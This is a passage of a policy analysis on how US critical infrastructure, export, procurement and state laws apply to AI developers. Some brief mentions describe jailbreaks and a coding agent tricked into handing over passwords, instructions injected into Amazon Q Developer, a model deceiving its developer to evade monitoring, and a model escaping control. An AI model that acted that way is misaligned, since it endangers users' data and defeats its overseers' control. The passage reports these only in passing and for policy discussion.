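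The protection covers "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures. Indicators include malicious code, signs that an attacker is probing a network, and software vulnerabilities. An AI developer could share the internet addresses hackers used to reach its servers, or a flaw its model found in a widely used program.

It is less clear whether the act covers jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The act defines a security control as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its data. A prompt that makes a coding agent hand over a customer's passwords threatens confidentiality, so a description of it should qualify as an indicator. A prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent endangers people outside the system but doesn't harm the system or its data. This kind of jailbreak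 probably falls outside the act, even though developers may need to warn one another about it most.

The act also excludes conduct that violates only consumer terms of service. A developer that noticed a rival copying its model's abilities through ordinary consumer accounts would therefore have a weak claim to protection for telling other developers about it.

The act was in force on December 5, 2026, but was due to expire six days later. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September that a temporary spending package would move the expiry date to December 11. The act had already lapsed twice, according to *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026).

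About three dozen industry groups want a much longer extension and have asked Congress to renew the law for ten years, Geller (2026) reported in November in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*. The groups include banks and utilities, and their proposal would keep the liability protections in place through 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

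Starks's *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026) reported that the groups hoped to add the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The main obstacle was Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Paul would accept a long-term renewal only if it included a provision on speech.

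A third lapse would not make sharing illegal, and the act would still protect information that companies had shared before it expired. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to violate antitrust law. But their policy statement is weaker than a statutory exemption, so a developer's lawyers might want to review each exchange with a rival, which could take longer than an attack.

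### ANCHOR-CI

DHS shut down the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in March 2025. Without it, some industries became more guarded. The oil and gas sector, for example, stopped giving the government the findings of its cyber working group, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies.

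DHS established the replacement, ANCHOR-CI, in a Federal Register notice on July 1, 2026. Smart Cities Dive describes four types of council:

- sector councils, with separate groups for companies and government agencies, as under CIPAC
- cross-sector councils, for problems that arise where sectors depend on one another
- industry councils, for industries that span several sectors
- regional councils, for the infrastructure of a particular area

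All four councils only give advice. They provide "group advice and recommendations" to the Secretary of Homeland Security through CISA's director, according to the notice's summary, which is reproduced in Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026).

An industry council might suit AI developers better than membership in the IT Sector alongside hundreds of software companies. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, an article by former CISA official Kelly Rae Murray, lists cloud providers, data center operators and advanced technology firms among the businesses that serve several sectors and have had no obvious place in the old system.

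#### How members get their seats

The biggest change from CIPAC is who chooses the members. CISA's *Charters and Membership* describes the old sector councils as "self-organized and self-governed". Under ANCHOR-CI, the agency responsible for a sector can recommend members, but CISA's director makes the final decision, according to FDD. The director can also appoint members whom nobody proposed. Murray adds that CISA must approve the councils and their leaders.

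Members don't have to own critical infrastructure. The HIPAA Journal's *ANCHOR-CI Framework Strengthens Partnerships and Information Sharing to Secure Critical Infrastructure* lists four sources of members: infrastructure owners and operators with their trade associations, government agencies, organizations directly responsible for security and resilience, and other private companies. AFCEA, an association for defense and security professionals, describes the last group as including entities in emerging industries. Anthropic could therefore join even if CISA considered none of its systems critical.

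Central control could help AI developers, since CISA could invite them within days of a new threat instead of waiting for an existing council to agree. It could also make members more cautious, because a company that wanted to keep its seat might hesitate to criticize CISA. Murray notes that some people may question whether council discussions will stay candid if the government picks the participants.

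#### What the new system leaves out

Published accounts disagree about whether ANCHOR-CI keeps CIPAC's legal protections. FDD says it does. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* says DHS dropped the liability protections that let executives discuss incidents without antitrust or regulatory exposure. The HIPAA Journal says both that ANCHOR-CI keeps CIPAC's protections and that DHS dropped the liability protections.

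Much of this disagreement comes from using "legal protections" to mean both an exemption from open-meeting rules and protection from liability. ANCHOR-CI keeps CIPAC's exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires advisory bodies to hold open meetings and make their records public. The new notice cites "the sensitive nature of the subject matter", according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. CIPAC was also exempt, although the article presents the exemption as a key difference between the two. The notice contains no protection from liability.

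It is unclear how much CIPAC itself could have protected companies from liability. DHS relied on section 871 of the Homeland Security Act, which lets the secretary create advisory committees and exempt them from the open-meeting law. The section does not let the secretary exempt companies from antitrust law or block lawsuits. Companies may have felt safe because the meetings were confidential and other laws, including the 2015 act, protected some of what they said there. Their concern is still real, because a company that fears a lawsuit may stay quiet even if CIPAC never protected it from one.

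The gap could matter to AI developers. If OpenAI told Anthropic at a council meeting how hackers had entered its network, the 2015 act would probably protect it for as long as the act remained in force. But if the leading developers agreed at the same meeting to delay their next models until utilities had fixed the flaws those models could exploit, they would be competitors agreeing on when to release products. Neither the act nor the meeting's confidentiality would protect them from an antitrust suit, even if the delay was sensible.

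The notice also leaves out many of the administrative rules in CIPAC's charter, such as those on ethics, meetings and record-keeping. Murray expects CISA to put them in later bylaws. ANCHOR-CI will run for two years unless the secretary extends it, according to HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure*. Some in industry have complained that two years is too short, but section 871 sets that limit for any committee the secretary creates under it.

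#### Hayden's account

In August 2026, CyberScoop attributed a stronger claim to former DHS official Matt Hayden, that ANCHOR-CI authorizes CISA's director to add individual companies to existing critical infrastructure sectors. If this were right, the director alone could assign an AI developer to a sector.

The claim is probably a loose description of the power to appoint council members. Every detailed account of the notice describes that power, and none mentions a power to assign companies to sectors. The sentence was the reporter's paraphrase, so Hayden may have put it more carefully. It would also be strange for an advisory committee to have such a power, since a company's sector depends on the work it does.

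A seat on the IT Sector's council would not prove that a developer belonged to the sector, because the director can appoint companies from outside it. It also would not put the developer on the Section 9 list or make it a covered entity under CIRCIA.

### The planned AI information sharing center

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a DHS-led AI counterpart to the IT-ISAC to share information about AI security threats across the critical infrastructure sectors.

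In February 2026, CyberScoop reported that Andersen, then a senior CISA official, had discussed plans to develop the center. The center does not appear to have opened by early December. The White House task force has since taken up some of the same subjects without CISA, so the center may have a smaller role than the 2025 plan gave it, or none.

Developers do not have to wait for a separate AI information-sharing center, since the IT-ISAC already has AI companies among its members. A separate center could concentrate on problems that most software companies don't have, such as poisoned training data or attempts to steal model weights. But attacks on developers often begin the same way as attacks on other companies, with a stolen password or an unpatched server, and members of an AI-only center might learn about such methods later.

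Neither kind of membership would change a developer's legal classification. The 2015 act protects companies equally whether they share information through such centers or directly with each other.

### Investment, defense production, sentencing and sanctions

Four other bodies of law use "critical infrastructure" in their own ways. An AI developer can qualify under one and not another.

| Area of law | What counts as critical infrastructure | Does an AI developer qualify now? | Main effect |
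|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign investment review | For minority stakes, types of asset on a Treasury Department list | Not because of its models, but possibly because of cables or other network assets it owns | The government can review, restrict or block an investment |
| Defense Production Act | Systems so vital that their "degradation or destruction" would be debilitating | Probably not, but it doesn't need to | The government can put its own orders first |
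| Sentencing guidelines | Systems and assets "vital" to defense, security, the economy or public health | Possibly, if infrastructure operators rely on its systems | Longer recommended sentences for hackers |
| Cyber sanctions | The sectors named in PPD-21 | Yes, through the IT Sector | The government can freeze a foreign attacker's US property |

#### Foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, an interagency body led by the Treasury, can review any deal that would give a foreign buyer control of an American business. If a foreign company tried to buy Anthropic, the committee could review the purchase whether or not Anthropic counted as critical infrastructure.

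Classification also matters for smaller investments. In 2018 Congress let the committee review some minority investments in businesses that deal with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The committee can review them only if the investor gets more than shares, such as a board seat, access to private technical information or a say in important decisions.

The statute defines critical infrastructure almost as the 2001 law does, but counts only a debilitating impact on national security. For minority investments, the Treasury narrowed this further in 2020 with a list of specific assets and activities. The list includes certain undersea cables, internet exchange points, and data centers where undersea cables come ashore, as well as some power plants, refineries and ports. It has no entry for AI models or for data centers in general.

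A developer that rents its computing would therefore not be on the list, while one that owns undersea cables, as Google does, could be. But the committee's authority probably covers most large developers for other reasons. Users ask chatbots about their symptoms, so a chatbot company may hold identifiable health information about more than a million people, which can count as sensitive personal data. A developer whose technology is under certain export controls would also be covered.

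A foreign government's investment fund might want to buy 4% of an AI developer and take a seat on its board. If the developer qualifies by any of these routes, the committee can examine the deal and demand conditions, such as keeping the fund away from technical information, and the president can block it. These powers protect the developer's secrets, but they can also delay or deter investment it needs for chips.

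#### Defense production

The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept certain orders and fill them ahead of others when this is necessary for "national defense". Congress defined that term to include homeland security, emergency preparedness, and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". The act's main powers expire unless Congress periodically renews them.

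The act's definition of critical infrastructure covers systems whose "degradation or destruction" would be debilitating, while the 2001 law uses the phrase "incapacity or destruction". A tampered model that keeps running but gives worse answers easily fits "degradation". But the harm must still be debilitating, so most AI developers' systems would probably not meet this definition either.

This hardly affects the government's power over a developer, because the infrastructure that needs protecting can belong to someone else. If hackers shut down part of the power grid, the government could order a developer to serve the utilities' security teams before its other customers. The order would be for national defense because the grid is critical infrastructure, whether or not the developer is.

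In return, the act would shield the developer from liability for breaking other contracts in order to comply, so a bank whose requests were delayed as a result could not win damages. The government can also use the act to finance production, though the recipient does not have to be critical infrastructure for that either. The developer's main risk is losing control over scarce computing capacity. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject an order for something it does not supply, but it is unclear whether a model without its usual safeguards would count as a different product.

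#### Sentencing

Federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer sentences for hackers who attack critical infrastructure. Judges must consider the guidelines but do not have to follow them.

For someone convicted under the main federal hacking law, the offense level increases by two if the crime involved a computer system used to maintain or operate critical infrastructure. The increase is four levels if the conviction was for intentionally damaging a computer, and six if the crime substantially disrupted critical infrastructure. A substantial disruption also raises the offense level to at least 24. At level 24, the recommended sentence for a person with little or no criminal record is 51 to 63 months in prison.

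In the guidelines, critical infrastructure means systems and assets that are "vital" to the country's defense, security or economy, or to public health or safety. The definition leaves out the words "so vital" and "debilitating". For years, the commentary suggested an even higher sentence if the disruption had a debilitating impact on the country, which implies that the ordinary increases do not require such an impact.

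The sentencing guidelines' examples of critical infrastructure include power delivery, telecommunications and banking, but not software or AI. An AI developer's servers could still qualify if a utility used them to run its equipment, because the sentencing increase covers computer systems used to operate critical infrastructure. A hacker who disabled a chatbot that people used for recipes and homework would be unlikely to get the increase.

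Developers gain little from this directly. A longer possible sentence may deter some criminals in the United States, but it is less likely to deter a hacker working for a foreign government that will not extradite its own agents.

#### Sanctions

Sanctions can affect attackers whom the US cannot arrest. A 2015 executive order, which later presidents have amended, allows the Treasury to freeze the US property of foreigners behind serious cyberattacks and bar Americans from doing business with them. One ground for sanctions is harming or compromising services provided by an entity in a "critical infrastructure sector", which the order defined as any sector in PPD-21.

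An AI developer already qualifies on this ground because it belongs to the IT Sector, and it does not have to show that losing its services would debilitate the country. The attack must still pose a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability, so a brief attack on a small chatbot company would probably not be enough.

The order also covers the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage or private gain, whatever the victim's sector, and this ground fits the theft of model weights better. Theft by a foreign government purely for espionage is harder to fit under that wording, though the Treasury may have other grounds for sanctioning the people involved.

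Treasury sanctions on a hacking group could also make it illegal for a developer to pay the group not to publish the weights it stole, even if the developer did not know who the hackers were.

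## What classification does not require of an AI developer

Once CIRCIA takes effect, many AI developers will have to report cyber incidents because they belong to a critical infrastructure sector. Membership will require almost nothing else of them. Anthropic's membership in such a sector, for example, does not mean that it needs a license or that inspectors check how it guards its model weights. Governments have put pressure on developers and given them some duties, but they have done so through export controls, procurement rules and state laws.

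### Duties that do not exist

Being in the IT Sector or on the Section 9 list does not require a developer to get a license before training or releasing a model. The 2001 statute imposes no duties on owners, and the presidential directives on the sectors give instructions to agencies.

Classification also doesn't require a developer to let anyone test a model before release. CISA's role as the Sector Risk Management Agency for the IT Sector gives it no power to inspect a company's products before they go on sale.

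Federal infrastructure policy leaves the security of model weights to the developer as well. In June 2026, Trump told defense, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on securing data centers and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests this could include joint testing and technical support, but mentions no minimum standard that a developer would have to meet.

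No sector rule limits a model's capabilities, and no official can order a developer to stop training because of its sector. CISA has few binding powers. Its binding directives apply to federal agencies' computer systems, as the Congressional Research Service explains. It can also subpoena an internet provider to find out who owns a vulnerable system, but it can then only warn the owner. It could not make a developer fix a vulnerable server that stores model weights.

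### Why some sectors face binding rules

Power companies, nuclear plants and pipeline operators do face binding security rules, because Congress passed separate laws to regulate them.

In 2005 Congress gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission authority over mandatory reliability standards for the bulk power system, including cybersecurity standards. Under another law, the Energy Secretary can order grid operators to take emergency measures after an attack. Nuclear plants need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also oversees how they protect their reactors. DHS is the sector risk management agency for the nuclear sector, but it does not issue the licenses.

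Pipelines belong to the Transportation Systems sector. After the Colonial Pipeline attack in 2021, the Transportation Security Administration ordered major pipeline operators to improve their cybersecurity. It could do so because Congress had given it power over transportation security twenty years earlier.

The chemical industry remained a critical infrastructure sector after its federal antiterrorism standards lapsed. CISA enforced those standards at high-risk chemical plants until the program's legal authority expired in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but a motion to consider the bill was blocked in the Senate. After the expiration, CISA's inspectors could offer only voluntary help.

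The IT Sector has no comparable security law and no general regulator. Consumer protection and securities laws apply to AI developers as they do to other companies, and the Federal Communications Commission regulates some of the phone and cable companies that carry their traffic. None of these laws lets CISA set security standards for software companies.

### NSM-22's minimum requirements

In NSM-22, Biden called requiring and enforcing minimum security standards "a primary responsibility of the Federal Government". But a president can only tell agencies to use powers they already have, and CISA had no power to impose such standards on the IT Sector. The law firm Freshfields put the deadline for agencies to review gaps in their powers and propose legislation to fill them at January 25, 2025, five days after Biden left office.

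Even a relevant statute may not give an agency enough authority to impose cybersecurity requirements. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency, relying on drinking water law, told states to check water systems' cybersecurity during routine inspections. Three states sued, a federal appeals court put the policy on hold, and the agency withdrew it that October. CISA would have had a weaker statutory basis if it had tried to regulate AI developers.

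Biden's instructions on federal purchasing were more promising, because a developer that wanted federal customers might have had to accept security terms. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the Trump administration eliminated parts of a Biden order that would have added cybersecurity requirements for federal contractors. The administration's March 2026 cyber strategy also promised to streamline cyber regulations.

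### Executive Order 14409

The federal government's main program for testing models before release is voluntary. Trump created it on June 2, 2026, with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directs officials to measure models' hacking abilities with classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model".

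A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help officials choose those partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

A president probably could not have created such a requirement alone. Just Security argued that the administration would have needed a new or existing statute to rely on, and that the order did not cite one.

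Whether a model is covered depends on what it can do, regardless of its developer's sector. A research lab with no customers might not belong to the IT Sector, but its model could qualify as easily as one of Anthropic's. Most companies in the IT Sector will never make a covered model.

Trump's order treats critical infrastructure mainly as something to protect, and AI developers as suppliers of tools for protecting it. It directs CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

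The administration finalized the framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it leaves out open models and covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders could not check which models it covered.

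### Whether "voluntary" means voluntary

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it would need a license to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic responded by cutting off every user. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

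This was a real licensing requirement, but Commerce based it on export control law. Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, but its letter covered foreign nationals from every country. To restrict foreigners inside the United States, Commerce also had to treat using a model as a "release" of the underlying technology. Users see only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. Commerce had also previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

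Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers. The essay responds that people can also reverse engineer ordinary software, yet the same rules do not count giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

OpenAI also became more cautious, limiting the June 26 launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. By July 8 the administration had cleared a broad release. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the export letter implicitly threatened every developer and made the framework "voluntary" in name only.

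Conner is persuasive about the pressure on developers. A developer that has watched a competitor lose its best products overnight will probably agree to a short delay. But calling the result a licensing system somewhat overstates the evidence, since a developer that refused to take part would not have violated the order. To stop a release, the government would have to use another law, and a court might reject an argument as strained as the one in the June letter. The pressure also came from export controls, and would have been the same if neither company had belonged to a critical infrastructure sector.

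### State laws on frontier AI

The clearest safety duties come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and secure unreleased model weights, and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

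New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers above the same revenue threshold will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, with the audits beginning in 2028.

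These laws require more of developers than sector membership does, though none of them requires a license. California mostly lets developers write their own standards and then holds them to those standards. A developer with weak standards could therefore comply more easily than one with strict standards.

California's reporting rule covers some events that CIRCIA handles badly. A developer must report when a model deceives it to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behavior shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. But a developer must report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, while CIRCIA is likely to cover many more thefts.

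Congress could override these laws. Trump's December 2025 order discouraged state regulation of AI, but Morrison Foerster (2025) describes the order as asking Congress for a national framework that would preempt state laws. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have temporarily preempted certain state laws, according to Pillsbury. Executive Order 14409 did not address preemption, and Congress had not overridden the three state laws by early December.

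### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a much more damaging label than any in infrastructure policy. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions.

The designation rests on procurement law, which lets agencies exclude a supplier they consider a security risk from certain contracts. It can also keep the supplier's products out of other contractors' government work. It does not stop Anthropic from selling Claude to a bank with no federal contracts or from training new models.

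On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it had lost, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

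A company could be both critical infrastructure and a supply-chain risk. Even if the country could not do without Claude, the Pentagon might still worry about what Anthropic could do to the models it supplied. Procurement law does not exempt companies in critical infrastructure sectors.

### Protecting a system and controlling its effects

Infrastructure policy is meant to keep important systems running. CISA can help a developer keep intruders out and recover from an outage, which reduces the danger of stolen weights or sabotaged training. But many of the catastrophic risks people associate with frontier AI can arise while a model is running without interruption.

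The Center for American Progress cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which divides the risks of frontier AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misuse can happen without any failure at the developer. Mass job losses, one of the systemic risks, would come from models working well enough to replace people.

Malfunctions are closer to what infrastructure agencies deal with, but the report includes loss of control as a type of malfunction. A model that had escaped its developer's control might be fully operational, and restoring its service would make things worse.

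Protecting a system can also conflict with controlling its effects. According to MeriTalk, Anthropic believed the June export letter was a response to "a narrow potential jailbreak", which would mean officials were worried about what users could get a working model to do. The government accepted losing two leading models for 18 days to prevent such misuse. If several utilities had depended on Fable 5, CISA would have had good reason to want it back online, whatever Commerce thought about the jailbreak.

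The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes plants guard against attackers and also decides whether a reactor is safe enough to run. Its power to refuse a license comes from the Atomic Energy Act, which is decades older than the critical infrastructure sectors. Congress could pass a similar law for AI without first classifying developers as critical infrastructure.

Infrastructure policy can still reduce the harm from a working model by protecting the likely targets. Executive Order 14409 takes this approach by giving some defenders early access to models that are good at finding software flaws. A utility that fixes its flaws in time is safer from anyone who later uses such a model to attack it. The order does much less about biological weapons, because a model that is dangerously good at biology could still fall below the order's threshold, which measures only cyber capabilities.

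## Whether a separate AI sector would add anything

OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to the IT Sector, but some advocates want the president to create a separate sector for AI. A new sector could give developers their own industry council, an up-to-date security plan, and officials who specialize in AI. It would not by itself impose security standards, and it probably would not extend CIRCIA, the incident-reporting law, to any company outside the existing sectors.

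### How a sector is created

Presidents have drawn up the list of sectors since the 1990s. In section 9002 of the 2021 defense authorization act, Congress added a regular review, which has four steps in the U.S. Code's *Sector Risk Management Agencies*:

1. At least once every five years, the Secretary of Homeland Security evaluates the sectors and the agencies responsible for them.
2. The secretary recommends any changes to the president.
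3. Within 180 days, the president decides what to change and explains the decision to Congress.
4. The government publishes any new designation in the Federal Register.

The president can reject a recommendation, and the act doesn't require him to wait for one, so Trump could probably create an AI sector whenever he chose. Congress could also create one by statute. In 2023 and 2024, members introduced bills to create a space sector, as the Congressional Research Service noted, but none had created one by the time of NSM-22.

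The first review missed both of its deadlines. DHS's report was due by the end of June 2021 but is dated November 12. Biden then took about a year to reply, twice as long as the act allows. In the White House's *Letter from the President to Select Congressional Leadership* (2022), he told Congress he had no critical concerns about the findings or recommendations.

In that report, the Department of Homeland Security (2021) proposed five questions for judging a possible new sector:

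1. Is it a logical collection of assets, systems or networks?
2. Does it provide a common function to the economy, government or society?
3. Could disrupting it have a debilitating impact on security, the economy, or public health or safety?
4. Does it face risks that existing arrangements don't fully address?
5. Do its main participants need a partnership beyond the ones they already have?

CISA would recommend a new sector only if the answer to all five questions was yes. The department expected officials to answer them through discussion with industry and other agencies, and said the process was not "a fixed algorithm". The questions don't bind the president.

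The department counted at least 12 revisions to the list between 1996 and 2021. In 2008 the Secretary of Homeland Security added Critical Manufacturing, using a power that President Bush had delegated. In 2017 elections became a subsector of Government Facilities, which gave them formal recognition without creating a new sector.

A second review was due in 2026, five years after the first. DHS probably has not carried it out, but this is unclear because an evaluation that recommended no changes would not have to be published. According to GAO, CISA was still waiting in July 2026 for the White House to finish reviewing NSM-22 before it worked on new sector risk assessments, and it estimated a completion date of March 31, 2027. DHS could also argue that the interagency review before NSM-22 counted as an evaluation, which would move the next deadline to about 2029.

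### Space and the bioeconomy

In 2021 DHS recommended evaluating space systems and the bioeconomy (industries based on biotechnology and biological materials) as possible new sectors. In 2023 a think tank that continues the work of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission called for a space sector, partly because adversaries had already attacked space systems and other sectors depended on them.

Biden added neither a space sector nor a bioeconomy sector in 2024. *The Invisible Backbone*, the August 2026 report from Americans for Responsible Innovation that makes the main case for an AI sector, cites *WIRED* for senior officials' reasons. The officials said a separate space sector did not "make sense" because space was already so much a part of "many different sectors", and that risks to the bioeconomy "were not unique enough to merit a new sector".

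The advocacy group thinks AI would qualify as a separate sector even though space and the bioeconomy did not. It argues that other agencies already regulated the main risks from those two fields, while no agency has comparable authority over AI. It also argues that AI faces unusual threats, such as poisoned training data.

The space precedent is less helpful than the group suggests. The officials' stated objection was that space was spread across many sectors, and much of the group's case for an AI sector is that AI is too. An official who applied the 2024 reasoning consistently could therefore reject an AI sector. The group has a better argument about the bioeconomy, because officials objected that the bioeconomy's risks were too ordinary.

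### The case for an AI sector

The group's AI sector would have four parts:

- **Model development:** the designs, weights, and training and evaluation software of frontier developers and other research organizations
- **Computing:** the specialized data centers and hardware that run AI
- **Hardware manufacturing:** chip design, chip factories and their supply chain
- **Delivery:** the platforms that turn models into services people can use

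A separate AI sector would include organizations and facilities whose "primary purpose" is developing or running AI. It would also cover some outside infrastructure built for AI, such as the fiber between AI data centers or a power plant on a data center's site.

Anthropic clearly fits this definition, as does a data center full of AI chips. An ordinary cloud region that rents servers to banks, airlines and a few AI developers probably does not. A two-person company selling a homework chatbot also fits, because the definition has no test of size or importance. The Mercatus Center criticized the existing sectors for the same breadth. The group partly addresses the problem by asking CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to sort AI systems by capability, use and potential harm.

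The group condenses CISA's five questions into four criteria by merging the first two, on whether the sector is coherent and has a common function. It cites the spread of AI through government and business. For example, AI-related federal contracts grew by almost 150%, to $675 million, in the year to August 2023, and 64% of federal employees in a 2024 survey used AI daily or several times a week. These figures measure only adoption, but that is enough for the merged criterion, because a sector can have a common function even if the country could manage without it.

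Adoption isn't enough to show that a disruption would be debilitating. The group's best evidence for this is that a few companies make the models that many others build on, so one flaw could spread widely. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. They failed to run only because of a syntax error.

Much of the group's other evidence is about what could disrupt AI. The group warns that losing 0.1% of the data sent between chips can stall a training run, and that an attack on a large electrical transformer could shut down a data center for months. These are good reasons to protect AI facilities, but a stalled training run would have little effect on the country.

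AI may still meet this criterion, because CISA asks only whether disrupting the sector as a whole *could* be debilitating. Past outages don't show how the country would cope with losing every leading developer at once.

The group makes a stronger case that existing arrangements leave risks unaddressed. No federal agency can set general security standards for AI developers. The group cites a 2024 study by the research organization RAND that found 38 ways to steal a developer's model weights. The group also doubts that private companies can defend themselves against foreign governments without help.

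The description of AI's vulnerabilities as "without parallels in other sectors" overstates how unusual the risks are. DHS was already worried about sabotaged software in 2009, and a few companies also dominate operating systems. But existing arrangements could still fail to cover risks that aren't unique to AI.

The need for a new partnership is the hardest criterion to satisfy. CISA asks whether participants need one "beyond any existing collaboration mechanisms", which is much harder to show than the group's test of whether the sector would "meaningfully benefit" from coordination. AI companies can already join the IT-ISAC, and DHS had just created ANCHOR-CI, which allows councils for industries that span several sectors. The group would have to show that these are inadequate, for instance with a case in which developers could not warn each other about an attack because they had no sector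 of their own.

Most of what the group wants doesn't depend on a new sector.

| Proposal | What it would take |
|---|---|
| A lead agency for AI security | CISA already leads the IT Sector; a new sector could have a different agency |
| A list of systemically important AI companies | CISA can already name any organization that meets NSM-22's standard |
| Intelligence estimates about threats to AI, shared with companies | An instruction from the president |
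| Defense Production Act support for supply chains | Existing law, which doesn't require the supplier to be critical infrastructure |
| Enforceable security standards for AI data centers | An act of Congress |
| Research grants through DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | Money from Congress |

### Whether AI lacks recognition

The group starts from the premise that AI has no public-private coordination or information sharing because it lacks formal recognition as critical infrastructure. No sector is named for AI, but AI developers already belong to the IT Sector and can use its lead agency and information-sharing center.

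The group treats IT as one of several outside sectors on which AI depends, along with energy and water. Energy is outside the business of a developer like Anthropic, which doesn't sell electricity, but IT is not, because AI developers are software companies themselves.

The premise is more convincing as a complaint about neglect. The IT Sector's public plan is ten years old. Axios reported in May 2026 that CISA had never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and that it was not among the agencies with initial access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws. The lead agency for a developer's sector can therefore know little about the developer's most important product.

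Creating a sector would not necessarily fix this. CISA would still need people to write the new plan and run the new council. An AI security plan more than eight years old would be nearly useless, and CISA has a poor record of keeping plans current. In September 2021 DHS's inspector general criticized the agency for going that long without updating its national infrastructure plan, according to Nextgov's *CISA Highlights Space, Bioeconomy as Possible New Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2022).

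A president could get much of the benefit of a separate AI sector by telling CISA to update the IT Sector's plan, or by making AI a subsector of IT, just as elections are a subsector of Government Facilities. Either option would spare officials a dispute over where the IT Sector ends and the AI sector begins.

A separate AI sector would most help organizations that don't fit well into the existing sectors. For example, a research lab with no customers would clearly belong to the proposed sector, which would make it easier for the lab to get help from CISA.

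### Whether CIRCIA would cover a new sector

The group also says that designation would subject the AI sector to CIRCIA, but companies like OpenAI will almost certainly have to report under that law anyway, as members of the IT Sector.

Designating AI as a separate sector probably wouldn't bring companies outside the existing 16 sectors under CIRCIA. The law covers sectors "as defined in" PPD-21, which has no AI sector, and courts would probably treat that list as fixed.

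Section 9002, enacted the year before CIRCIA, supports this reading. In it, Congress referred to sectors designated under PPD-21 or "any successor or related document, or policy". Congress evidently knew how to include future lists, but it left that wording out of CIRCIA.

While PPD-21 was in force, one could reasonably have argued that the sectors "as defined in" it included later additions, because it let the Secretary of Homeland Security approve changes to them. But Biden rescinded it in 2024, so an AI sector created now would come from a new memorandum. A court might still think it odd for Congress to tie a reporting law to a list from 2013, but a company that received a subpoena would have a good defense.

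The group's definition would put the research lab with no customers in the AI sector, for example, but CIRCIA would probably still not apply, because the lab would belong to no sector on PPD-21's list. Making AI a subsector of IT would be legally safer, since PPD-21 lists IT. Even then, CISA's proposed criteria would probably not cover the lab, so the agency would have to add a criterion that did.

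A new sector could also create doubt about companies that CIRCIA clearly covers now. If the president moved AI developers out of the IT Sector, a developer might argue that it no longer belonged to any sector in PPD-21. This argument should fail, because selling software is IT work regardless of how the president classifies it. The president could avoid the dispute by stating that developers belong to both sectors, or Congress could amend CIRCIA to cover sectors created after PPD-21.

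### The choice of a lead agency

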